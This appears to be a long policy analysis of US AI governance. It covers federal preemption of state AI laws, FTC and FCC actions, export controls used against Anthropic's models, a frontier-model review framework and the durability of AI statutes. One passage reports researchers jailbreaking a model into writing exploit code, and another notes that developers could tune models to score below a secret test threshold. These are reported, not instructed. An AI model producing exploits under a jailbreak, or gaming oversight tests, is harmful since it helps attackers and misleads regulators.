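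The administration has a stronger legal case here, because some grant statutes leave officials a lot of choice. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let the Justice Department run a competition for police hiring grants that gave extra points to departments that agreed to help with immigration enforcement. An agency might likewise favor states without strict AI laws in a competition for AI research money. Tying highway safety grants to a state's AI laws would be much harder to defend.

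### The two commissions

The order assigned tasks to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

Section 6 directs the FCC chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order does not cite a statute that gives the FCC this power. The commission's main law covers communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is not a form of either, even if people use it over the internet.

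A court has already rejected a similar attempt by the FCC. In 2017 the commission repealed most of its net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from writing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the ban on state rules because an agency that lacks the authority to regulate something also lacks the power to preempt state laws on it. To preempt state AI laws, the FCC would first have to show that Congress had given it authority over AI models. Section 6 takes effect only after Commerce publishes its list, so the commission has no deadline until then. State attorneys general objected to preemption within days of Trump's order, in a separate FCC proceeding on telephone and internet lines.

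Section 7, which has led to the most action, told the FTC chairman to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The commission was due to act by March 11 and voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed statement. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), the FTC would pursue companies that secretly steer their models toward goals, such as an ideological agenda, that users neither ask for nor reasonably expect. Ordinary factual errors by a model would not count as deception.

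The proposal used Colorado's 2024 act as its example. The FTC reasoned that a company might make its model less accurate to avoid liability for unequal outcomes, and that this would deceive users. It argued that federal law therefore impliedly preempts the act wherever the two conflict.

Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that, under the proposal, a company could comply with both the FTC Act and a law like Colorado's by telling users prominently that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. This weakens the FTC's reasoning. If a notice is enough to satisfy both laws, the FTC can't argue that obeying both is impossible. It would have to argue instead that the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve in the FTC Act. That is harder, because Congress wrote the ban on deception decades before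 AI companies existed and has long let states enforce their own consumer laws.

Critics also objected to the proposal as a whole. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that it would violate the First Amendment by making the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF (2026)). Another objection is that a policy statement explains how an agency plans to enforce the law and does not bind a court. By the end of November the statement was still a proposal, and Colorado had repealed the act it mainly addressed.

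### The recommendation to Congress

Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. This part raises no serious legal problem, since the Constitution directs the president to recommend measures to Congress. The White House released its nonbinding recommendations on March 20, 2026.

The order barred the advisers from proposing to preempt three kinds of otherwise lawful state rules: those on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on the state government's own purchase and use of AI. It also allowed for further exceptions. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, not to the task force, the Commerce list or the conditions on grants. The White House separately said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. The Justice Department's filing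 on Minnesota's ban on fake nude images is hard to reconcile with that promise, even though the department took no position on blocking the law.

### Whether only Congress can preempt

The administration's case rests on four steps:

1. AI companies sell the same models in every state, so one state's rules for developers affect business in all the others.
2. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read it as forbidding some state laws that interfere with that commerce, even when Congress has not acted.
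3. Existing federal statutes, such as the FTC Act, displace state laws that conflict with them.
4. Some state AI laws are therefore already invalid, and a president who tells officials to challenge them is enforcing the law as it stands.

The fourth step holds for lawsuits, since a judge decides each one, but it doesn't justify the grant conditions, which would punish a state for a law that no court had found invalid.

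The second step is weaker than it used to be. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. The Court refused to treat a state law as presumptively invalid just because it changes how companies in other states do business. The administration would have a better chance against a state law that favored local companies, but the main state AI laws don't. That may be why the Justice Department has relied on other arguments so far.

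The third step works only if a state law actually makes a company deceive people. The order claims only that Colorado's act "may even force" models to give false results. The act never took effect.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, has made the fullest case on the other side. In EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), filed with the FTC on July 31, it argues roughly as follows:

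1. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, so a president's policy cannot displace a state law.
2. The FTC has no authority to preempt state law directly, and following a state consumer protection law does not deceive anyone.
3. Congress has tried to preempt state AI laws and failed.
4. State AI laws therefore stay in force until Congress passes a statute that overrides them.

*Medellín* makes the first step very strong. The second is right about a policy statement but too broad as a general rule, because a regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. The FTC could try to write a binding rule on AI accuracy, but that would take much longer and face the same doubts about how far the ban on deception reaches. The third step helps mainly against the grant conditions, because the administration has to show that Congress authorized them.

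EPIC's conclusion also leaves out the courts, which can strike down a state AI law under the First Amendment or the equal protection guarantee without any new statute. States are most vulnerable to these court challenges, and the threat comes from companies at least as much as from the president. xAI brought the Colorado, Minnesota and California cases itself, and could have done so without the order.

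State officials and EPIC also object on practical grounds. If federal officials stop states from acting before Congress has written rules, nobody regulates the harm in the meantime, and Congress loses the chance to learn from what states have tried. The administration and industry respond with a familiar complaint about a patchwork of state rules, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, repeated in December 2026 (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). This is a fair argument for a federal statute, but it does not give the president the power to act in place of one.

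### What the states did next

State lawmakers kept introducing AI bills after the order. They introduced more than 1,200 in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first half of 2026, according to counts that EPIC cites. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered at least one. But more than 80 percent of the bills fail, and most of the rest deal with narrow subjects such as deepfakes or chatbots for children.

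Illinois legislators passed a bill that makes developers of the largest AI models hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar law had required. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, while states still faced the threat of losing broadband money. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent" (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026)). By October, Illinois, California and New York all had frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

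States have also backed away from broad laws that hold developers responsible for biased results, as Colorado did. The order may have contributed, since it singled out that kind of law. But governors of both parties were already vetoing or weakening such bills before Trump signed the order, mostly because they worried about driving away the industry.

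## Federal control of AI developers without a new law

Trump's December 2025 order targeted state rules for AI companies. Presidents have also regulated the companies directly, although Congress has passed no general law for that purpose. A president needs existing legal power to bind a private company, so Biden and Trump both used statutes that Congress wrote for other reasons, such as supplying the military and controlling exports. The powers each statute gives officials largely determined what the AI rules looked like.

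### Biden's reporting requirement

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that Biden signed on October 30, 2023, mostly instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also put duties on companies. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. Those powers include demanding information from companies about what they can produce.

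Biden used the Defense Production Act to learn about large AI models. A company had to report to the federal government if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The company had to describe its security during training, identify who held the model's weights, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

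The Defense Production Act was suited to requiring companies to provide information, but section 4.2 gave officials few options if that information worried them. A company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

Biden also used emergency powers to regulate foreigners' use of US cloud computing companies. His message to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*) cited an existing national emergency over cyberattacks to justify new record-keeping and reporting rules covering foreigners who rent American computers to train large AI models.

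Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the duties on companies ended immediately because they existed only in the order. The Commerce Department had proposed regulations for the model reports and the cloud records but had not finalized either. A final regulation would have stayed in force until the department went through the process of repealing it.

Three days later Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order. The White House budget office kept the rules it had issued under that order on how agencies use AI until it replaced them in April 2025. Biden's separate October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security remained in effect until June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

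Model testing also continued after the order was revoked, because the companies had agreed to it voluntarily. NIST, the federal standards agency, had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department unit that does the testing is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

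### The voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed the administration. On June 2 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for examining such models before release.

Under the order, the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model before the public does, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. An earlier outline of the order would have given the government 90 days,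 according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order names no statute as authority for the framework, and its section on frontier models disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration gave up little with that disclaimer, because courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory system that no statute authorized. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

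The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to enforce its request for records about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (2026, *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare).

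### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive security work. On June 12 the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company turned both versions off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

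The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

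Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and all eight could write the same exploit code (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These were the company's own tests, but the R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and also considered the requests routine defensive work. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous this jailbreak was, but it doesn't settle whether officials could reasonably have feared at the time that worse ones would follow.

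### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter applied to everyone in the world who was not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

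Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, but Commerce did not explain how Fable served any such use, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

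Even if the department can control AI models, letting someone use one is probably not an export. The export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users get answers to their requests without receiving the model's weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

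The department's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by collecting a huge number of its answers and training its own model on them. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay finds the argument weak because the rules exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from the program to its source code.

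Rozenshtein considered the department's authority plausible, but he was unsure whether remote use of a model is an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

No court is known to have decided the question. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge little to rule on. Anthropic restored access to the models on July 1.

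In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. Under the June 2 order, early access was optional. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and may have wanted to do more, but its best models were off the market during the negotiations, so it was in a poor position to refuse.

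### The request to OpenAI

The administration dealt with OpenAI without a formal order. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

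OpenAI complied but objected publicly, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including network defenders. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI announced a full release for July 9. When Axios reported that the government had approved the release, a White House official answered, "No such permission is required or granted."

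### Whether this is a licensing system

Conner and others call the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning companies need permission in practice even though no law requires it. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June 2 order set up an involuntary approval system from the start.

Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together they had that effect. The government asked for early access, then forced a company that had resisted it to withdraw its models. Two weeks later it asked a competitor to limit a release, and the competitor had strong reason to agree.

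The White House is right about the law in OpenAI's case, since the company could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone in June without breaking any known rule. But the official's denial doesn't fit what happened to Anthropic. The June 12 letter imposed an actual license requirement, and willfully violating export controls is a crime. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the restrictions, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported. Commerce had therefore licensed one company's models in the ordinary sense of the word, and "de facto licensing" is a fair description of what OpenAI went through. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the practice has continued while the framework is secret.

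### Contract terms and NSPM-11

Presidents have more legal freedom when the government is the customer. Trump used that freedom on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and covers the military, the intelligence agencies and other users of national security systems.

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a contract dispute in February, and Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in June. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also buy from several suppliers.

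Such a clause could affect a developer's safety work. When Anthropic changed Fable's filters in June, the model began refusing requests it had previously answered. If the military had been relying on the earlier version under an NSPM-11 clause, the company would probably have needed approval to make the change. The White House reasonably argues that soldiers can't rely on a tool that a vendor might alter during an operation. But the clause would also let officials keep an older version running after the developer had found it unsafe.

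Agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions of up to a year. If a company has broken its contract, the agency can terminate for default and often make it pay the extra cost of a replacement. Otherwise, the agency can still end most contracts "for convenience" but generally has to pay for work already done. Because the policies are broad, much of the conduct officials dislike would probably breach no contract term, and agencies would have to end those contracts for convenience.

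In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which also opposed Trump's order on state laws, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to privacy and constitutional rights. The memorandum requires agencies to respect both and makes their leaders accountable, but it also orders a classified annex, so outsiders can't see all the rules. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to write security terms for AI contractors, and a president cannot cancel that order as Trump canceled Biden's memorandum.

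### What presidents gain and what it costs

Speed is the main advantage of acting without Congress. Three days after a model's release, the Commerce Department took it away from its users within hours. The Senate needs longer than that for a single cloture vote. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting for 60 senators would have been unreasonable. Conner, a critic of the system, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic's models.

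Officials can also act on secret information, such as a classified test of models' hacking ability. Publishing the test would show attackers what the government fears most and help developers train their models to score below the threshold. The test also improves on Biden's order by measuring what a model can do instead of how much computing power went into it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that such a benchmark is a sturdier basis for reviewing models, though the Trump administration chose not to make review mandatory.

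The government could keep its test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal, so secrecy about those rules is harder to justify. The government did not explain its specific concern in the letter to Anthropic. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a model, since every known safeguard has some weakness. Without a published standard, nobody can check whether officials treat companies alike. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was still in court with Anthropic, celebrated the letter.

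These facts don't prove that the administration was punishing Anthropic, and the Amazon report gave it a genuine reason to act. But the same secrecy would hide a political motive if there were one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may tell users. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee.

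Courts offer limited protection. The 2018 export law exempts most of Commerce's decisions under it from the statute that normally lets judges overturn arbitrary agency action. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and Anthropic would have had a serious case that access to its models was not an export. It complied and negotiated instead, probably because its models would have stayed offline during a lawsuit and it would need the same officials' goodwill for its next release. A contractor has more protection because it can challenge the termination of its contract and collect money if it wins.

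Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by statute, which would require Congress to write a standard. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have that power, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Rules made this way also change quickly. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and Trump's administration has reversed itself within a single term. In May 2025 it rescinded a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the export-control list, saying the rule stifled innovation. Thirteen months later it was restricting models through a private letter with a weaker legal basis than the rule. A president who takes office in 2029 could withdraw the framework and NSPM-11 on the first day, but would still have the export law and the example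 of how Trump used it.

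## What makes an AI law last

A rule can end in four ways. It can expire on a date written into it, a later government can revoke it, a court can strike it down, or it can stay on the books without the money or staff to carry it out. A durable rule withstands all four. The table gives an AI example for each route and each kind of ending. No court appears to have struck down a federal AI statute, so the court column mostly describes likely challenges.

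| Route | Expires | A later government revokes it | A court strikes it down | Lacks money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | The AI Training Act (2022), on teaching federal purchasing staff about AI, ends in October 2032 | Only a new law could end the Take It Down Act (2025), which makes websites remove sexual deepfakes | Critics say the Take It Down Act's removal rule violates the First Amendment | Congress gave the National Science Foundation much less in fiscal 2024 than the CHIPS and Science Act had authorized |
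| Reconciliation | The 2025 budget act gave the Energy Department $150 million for AI, available only until September 30, 2026 | Congress could repeal the Secure America Act's standard for autonomous border towers | States could have challenged the 2025 moratorium's grant conditions | The tower standard stops mattering once the $3.45 billion is spent |
| Defense bill (NDAA) | The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee ends on December 31, 2027 | The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek lasts until Congress repeals it | The committee veto in the Coons–Reed weapons bill would probably fail if enacted | The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own |
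| Spending bill | The Wolf amendment, which limits the White House science office's AI work with China, lapses unless Congress renews it each year | Congress can leave the Wolf amendment out of any new spending bill | The Justice Department considers the Wolf amendment unconstitutional where it restricts diplomacy | The Wolf amendment needs little of either, because it works by withholding money |
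| Executive order | The cyberattack emergency behind Biden's proposed cloud-computing rules lapses unless the president renews it each year | Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order | Trump's plan to deny broadband money to states could fail, as his 2017 order on cities and immigration did | The Commerce Department unit that tests AI models depends on yearly funding |

Executive orders are the easiest to revoke. Biden's AI order was one of 78 executive actions that Trump revoked in a single order, which described the revocations as "the first of many steps" (Federal Register, 2025). Only Congress can repeal a statute, but its drafters still have to write it to withstand court challenges and make sure that someone can enforce it.

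### A clear grant of power

Congress usually has agencies write technical rules, and companies that dislike a rule can sue, arguing that the agency went further than the statute allows.

From 1984 to 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine gave agencies an advantage in these suits. If a statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it is well reasoned, consistent over time and based on the agency's expertise.

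Suppose a law requires developers to test "frontier models" before "releasing" them, and the Commerce Department decides that the requirement covers a model used only inside a company. Before 2024, a court would probably have upheld that decision if "releasing" was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Now the judge would choose the best reading, and a developer with a good argument from the word's dictionary meaning could win.

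Congress can avoid much of this problem by stating in the statute that the department may define both terms by regulation and revise the definitions. When a statute is best read as giving an agency discretion, a court checks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave sound reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists such express grants and more specific statutes among the ways Congress might respond to the ruling.

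According to *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024), Justice Elena Kagan worried when the Court heard the case that ending deference would make it harder for the government to "capture the opportunities, but also meet the challenges" of AI. The majority answered that agencies have no special skill in resolving ambiguous laws, and that Congress often leaves gaps by accident, without intending agencies to fill them.

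The ruling that overturned *Chevron* has a limited practical effect. It mainly affects lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under that doctrine since 2016, and it does not affect policy choices that Congress has clearly left to an agency. But new AI statutes will contain many terms that no court has interpreted, such as "model" and "deploy", so unclear wording will probably cause more problems for them than for older laws.

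Even an express grant of authority to an agency may not hold up in court. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists how judges should police such grants among the questions the Supreme Court left open. Courts also want clear authorization before an agency makes a decision of great economic importance, and the Constitution requires Congress to give the agency some principle to follow. A bare instruction to "make AI safe" would be weak on all these points. A better law would name the dangers the agency must reduce, list the duties it may impose, and leave the numbers and technical definitions to regulation.

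### Preemption that regulates companies

A federal AI law that also overrides state laws has to follow the constitutional rule that Congress can't give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). The case arose from a 1992 law that barred most states from authorizing sports betting but didn't make the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey later decided to allow sports betting, and the sports leagues sued.

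The Court ruled for New Jersey. Congress could have regulated sports betting directly, but it could not tell a state which laws to pass or keep. The Court said that a federal provision preempts state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private parties.

The justices then struck down the whole 1992 act, which had been in force for about 25 years. They concluded that Congress would not have wanted the parts aimed at private betting operators to stand alone. Congress can reduce this risk with a severability clause, which says that the rest of a law should stay in force if courts strike down one part.

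The test does not depend on a clause's wording. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act's bar on state price rules, which airlines invoked in *Morales*, is worded as an order to states. But the Court explained in *Murphy* that the act gives airlines a federal right to set their own prices, subject only to certain federal limits.

Supporters of the 2025 AI moratorium could have argued that it gave developers a similar right. But the House text came with almost no federal limits on what developers could do, so a judge might have seen only a command to states. Two sample clauses show the difference:

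> No State may enact a law on the safety of artificial intelligence models.

> A developer whose model has passed the tests required by this Act may offer it in every State, and no State may require further safety tests of that model.

The first clause resembles the betting law. The second clause gives a company a duty and a matching right, so it is much more likely to survive. It also displaces less state law, since California could keep SB 53's whistleblower protections. A federal floor would displace even less state law.

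### Enforcement and money

Congress must also decide who can enforce the law and what they can do to a company that breaks it. At a minimum, an agency regulating AI developers would need the power to demand documents, examine models and impose fines large enough to matter to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Even heavy penalties don't help if officials choose not to use them, and courts rarely order the executive branch to bring a case. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the 2024 TikTok law, which includes large fines for app stores. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that instruction for about a year while the administration arranged a deal for the app's US business.

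An AI law could still be enforced under a president who disliked it if the law let states sue as well as the federal government. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which makes websites get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, lets both the FTC and state attorneys general enforce it. The same arrangement in an AI law might also win over some state officials who oppose preemption, since they would lose some of their own laws but gain a federal one to enforce.

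Money is the other weak point, because an agency that depends on annual spending bills has to win its budget again every year. Congress can instead let an agency charge fees or give it a permanent source of funds, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Since its creation in 2010, the bureau has drawn its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024.

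A year later, Republicans used the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to cut the limit on the bureau's funding from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent. Permanent funding had spared the bureau a yearly budget fight, but it also made the bureau easier to cut through reconciliation, because a change to that funding fits the Byrd rule well. An AI agency funded the same way would be protected from a hostile appropriations committee, but a party with a bare majority in both chambers and a willing president could still cut its funding.

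### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Congress once before imposed a temporary ban on state laws about a new technology and later made it permanent. The Internet Tax Freedom Act barred state and local governments from taxing internet access. It also barred multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce, such as a higher sales tax on a book bought online than on the same book bought in a shop.

Congress passed the first ban in October 1998 as part of a huge spending package. The ban was to last three years, but Congress extended it eight times and then made it permanent. The table combines the dates in the U.S. Congress' *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), an annotated text of the law, with the history in the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016).

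| Enacted | Carried by | Ban to last until |
|---|---|---|
| October 21, 1998 | Spending package | October 1, 2001 |
| November 28, 2001 | Standalone bill | November 1, 2003 |
| December 3, 2004 | Standalone bill | November 1, 2007 |
| October 31, 2007 | Standalone bill | November 1, 2014 |
| September 2014 | Continuing resolution | December 11, 2014 |
| December 16, 2014 | Spending package | October 1, 2015 |
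| September 2015 | Continuing resolution | December 11, 2015 |
| December 2015 | Continuing resolution | December 22, 2015 |
| December 2015 | Spending package | October 1, 2016 |
| February 24, 2016 | Trade enforcement bill | Permanent |

Congress twice let the ban run out before renewing it, for about eight weeks in 2001 and for 13 months in 2003 and 2004. The first three renewals were bills of their own, but the last five, all within 16 months, were attached to bills that funded the government. The permanent version was part of a customs and trade bill, which the Senate passed 75–20, according to The Tax Adviser (2016).

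By then, ending the ban would have let states tax almost every household's internet bill, which few members of Congress would have wanted to defend. States had reason to object to the ban, since one estimate put the lost revenue at up to $6.5 billion a year. That figure assumes that every state and locality would have taxed internet access, so the real loss was probably smaller.

Congress had also softened the opposition at the start with a grandfather clause that let 13 states keep taxing internet access. Seven still did in 2016, collecting a combined $563 million a year, and the permanent law gave them until June 30, 2020 to stop.

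The House's proposed AI moratorium was much broader than the internet tax ban, which covered a few kinds of tax and left states free to regulate internet companies in every other way. The moratorium would have stopped enforcement of most state laws on AI, on subjects as different as privacy, election integrity and children's mental health, which is why Weil treats the tax ban as far narrower. The moratorium had no grandfather clause, so it would have suspended laws already in force, and its first term was ten years, compared with three for the tax ban.

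Neither ban replaced the state laws with federal ones. That matters less for a tax. Without a tax on internet access, states lose revenue and customers pay less, but without rules for a dangerous product, the people it harms bear the consequences. So the tax act shows that Congress can make a temporary ban on state laws permanent, but it is weak evidence that a ban on AI laws would also become permanent.

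### How long orders and statutes last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied how long executive orders last by examining those that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The study used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes over time. The results supported the theory that an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed features and the political climate after it is issued.

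Most executive orders outlive the president who signed them. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, finds that half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were altered, with 31 percent revoked and 21 percent amended. Presidents were less likely to change old orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or when the public disapproved of them.

Those figures can mislead, because many revocations only remove outdated orders. In 1986 Reagan canceled more than 360 orders at once, nearly all of them obsolete. The figures also include many orders that no later president had reason to oppose. Contested orders are less likely to last. In his first year George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, and on taking office Obama revoked nine of Bush's.

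Trump's February 2019 executive order promoting AI research stayed in force throughout Biden's term, probably because Democrats also wanted more AI research. Biden's 2023 order put duties on companies and became an issue in the 2024 campaign, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An order that regulates AI developers will probably be revoked whenever the presidency changes parties, unless both parties have come to accept it.

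Statutes are hard to repeal. *Undoing Past Policies* describes research by Ragusa and Nate Birkhead that sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types, including new laws, amendments and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber or become law, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between bills. Repeals succeeded mostly when the majority party was united and had just won power after a long time without it.

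A chart in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* follows landmark laws from one Congress to the next. The chance of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes, then steadily falls as companies and voters come to depend on it. By that pattern, the risk of repeal for an AI law passed in 2027 would peak around 2037.

Congress amends laws more often than it repeals them, and an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that significant laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, united ones. In a follow-up project, they also found that Congress amends laws sooner if it passed them under divided government.

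This contradicts the common belief that bipartisan laws last longest. It is probably partly because a compromise leaves both sides with something they still want to change, while a united majority can write the law it wants and protect it against later changes. Any AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from a divided government, so Congress would probably return to it fairly soon. But these studies measure when Congress changed a law, not whether the change did harm, and an AI law that went 20 years without amendment would probably be bad.

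### Whether AI rules should expire

Some supporters of AI rules want them to expire early, and their best argument is that lawmakers can't predict the technology. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations. If Congress had put that number in a statute, it would have stayed in law until Congress changed it, even if it became a poor guide to which models were dangerous.

An expiry date also makes supporters justify a law again if they want to keep it. A bad permanent law can survive for decades because repeals so rarely pass. An expiry date can help a bill pass too, since opponents give up less. Cruz cut the AI moratorium from ten years to five partly for that reason.

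The internet tax act gives this side some support. When Congress renewed the ban in 2004, it extended the ban to high-speed connections over phone lines, because some states had been taxing them as a telephone service, and it let states tax internet phone calls. The 2007 renewal ended grandfather protection for states that had since repealed their taxes. But in 2014 and 2015, expiry dates led Congress to renew the ban five times with little change to the policy.

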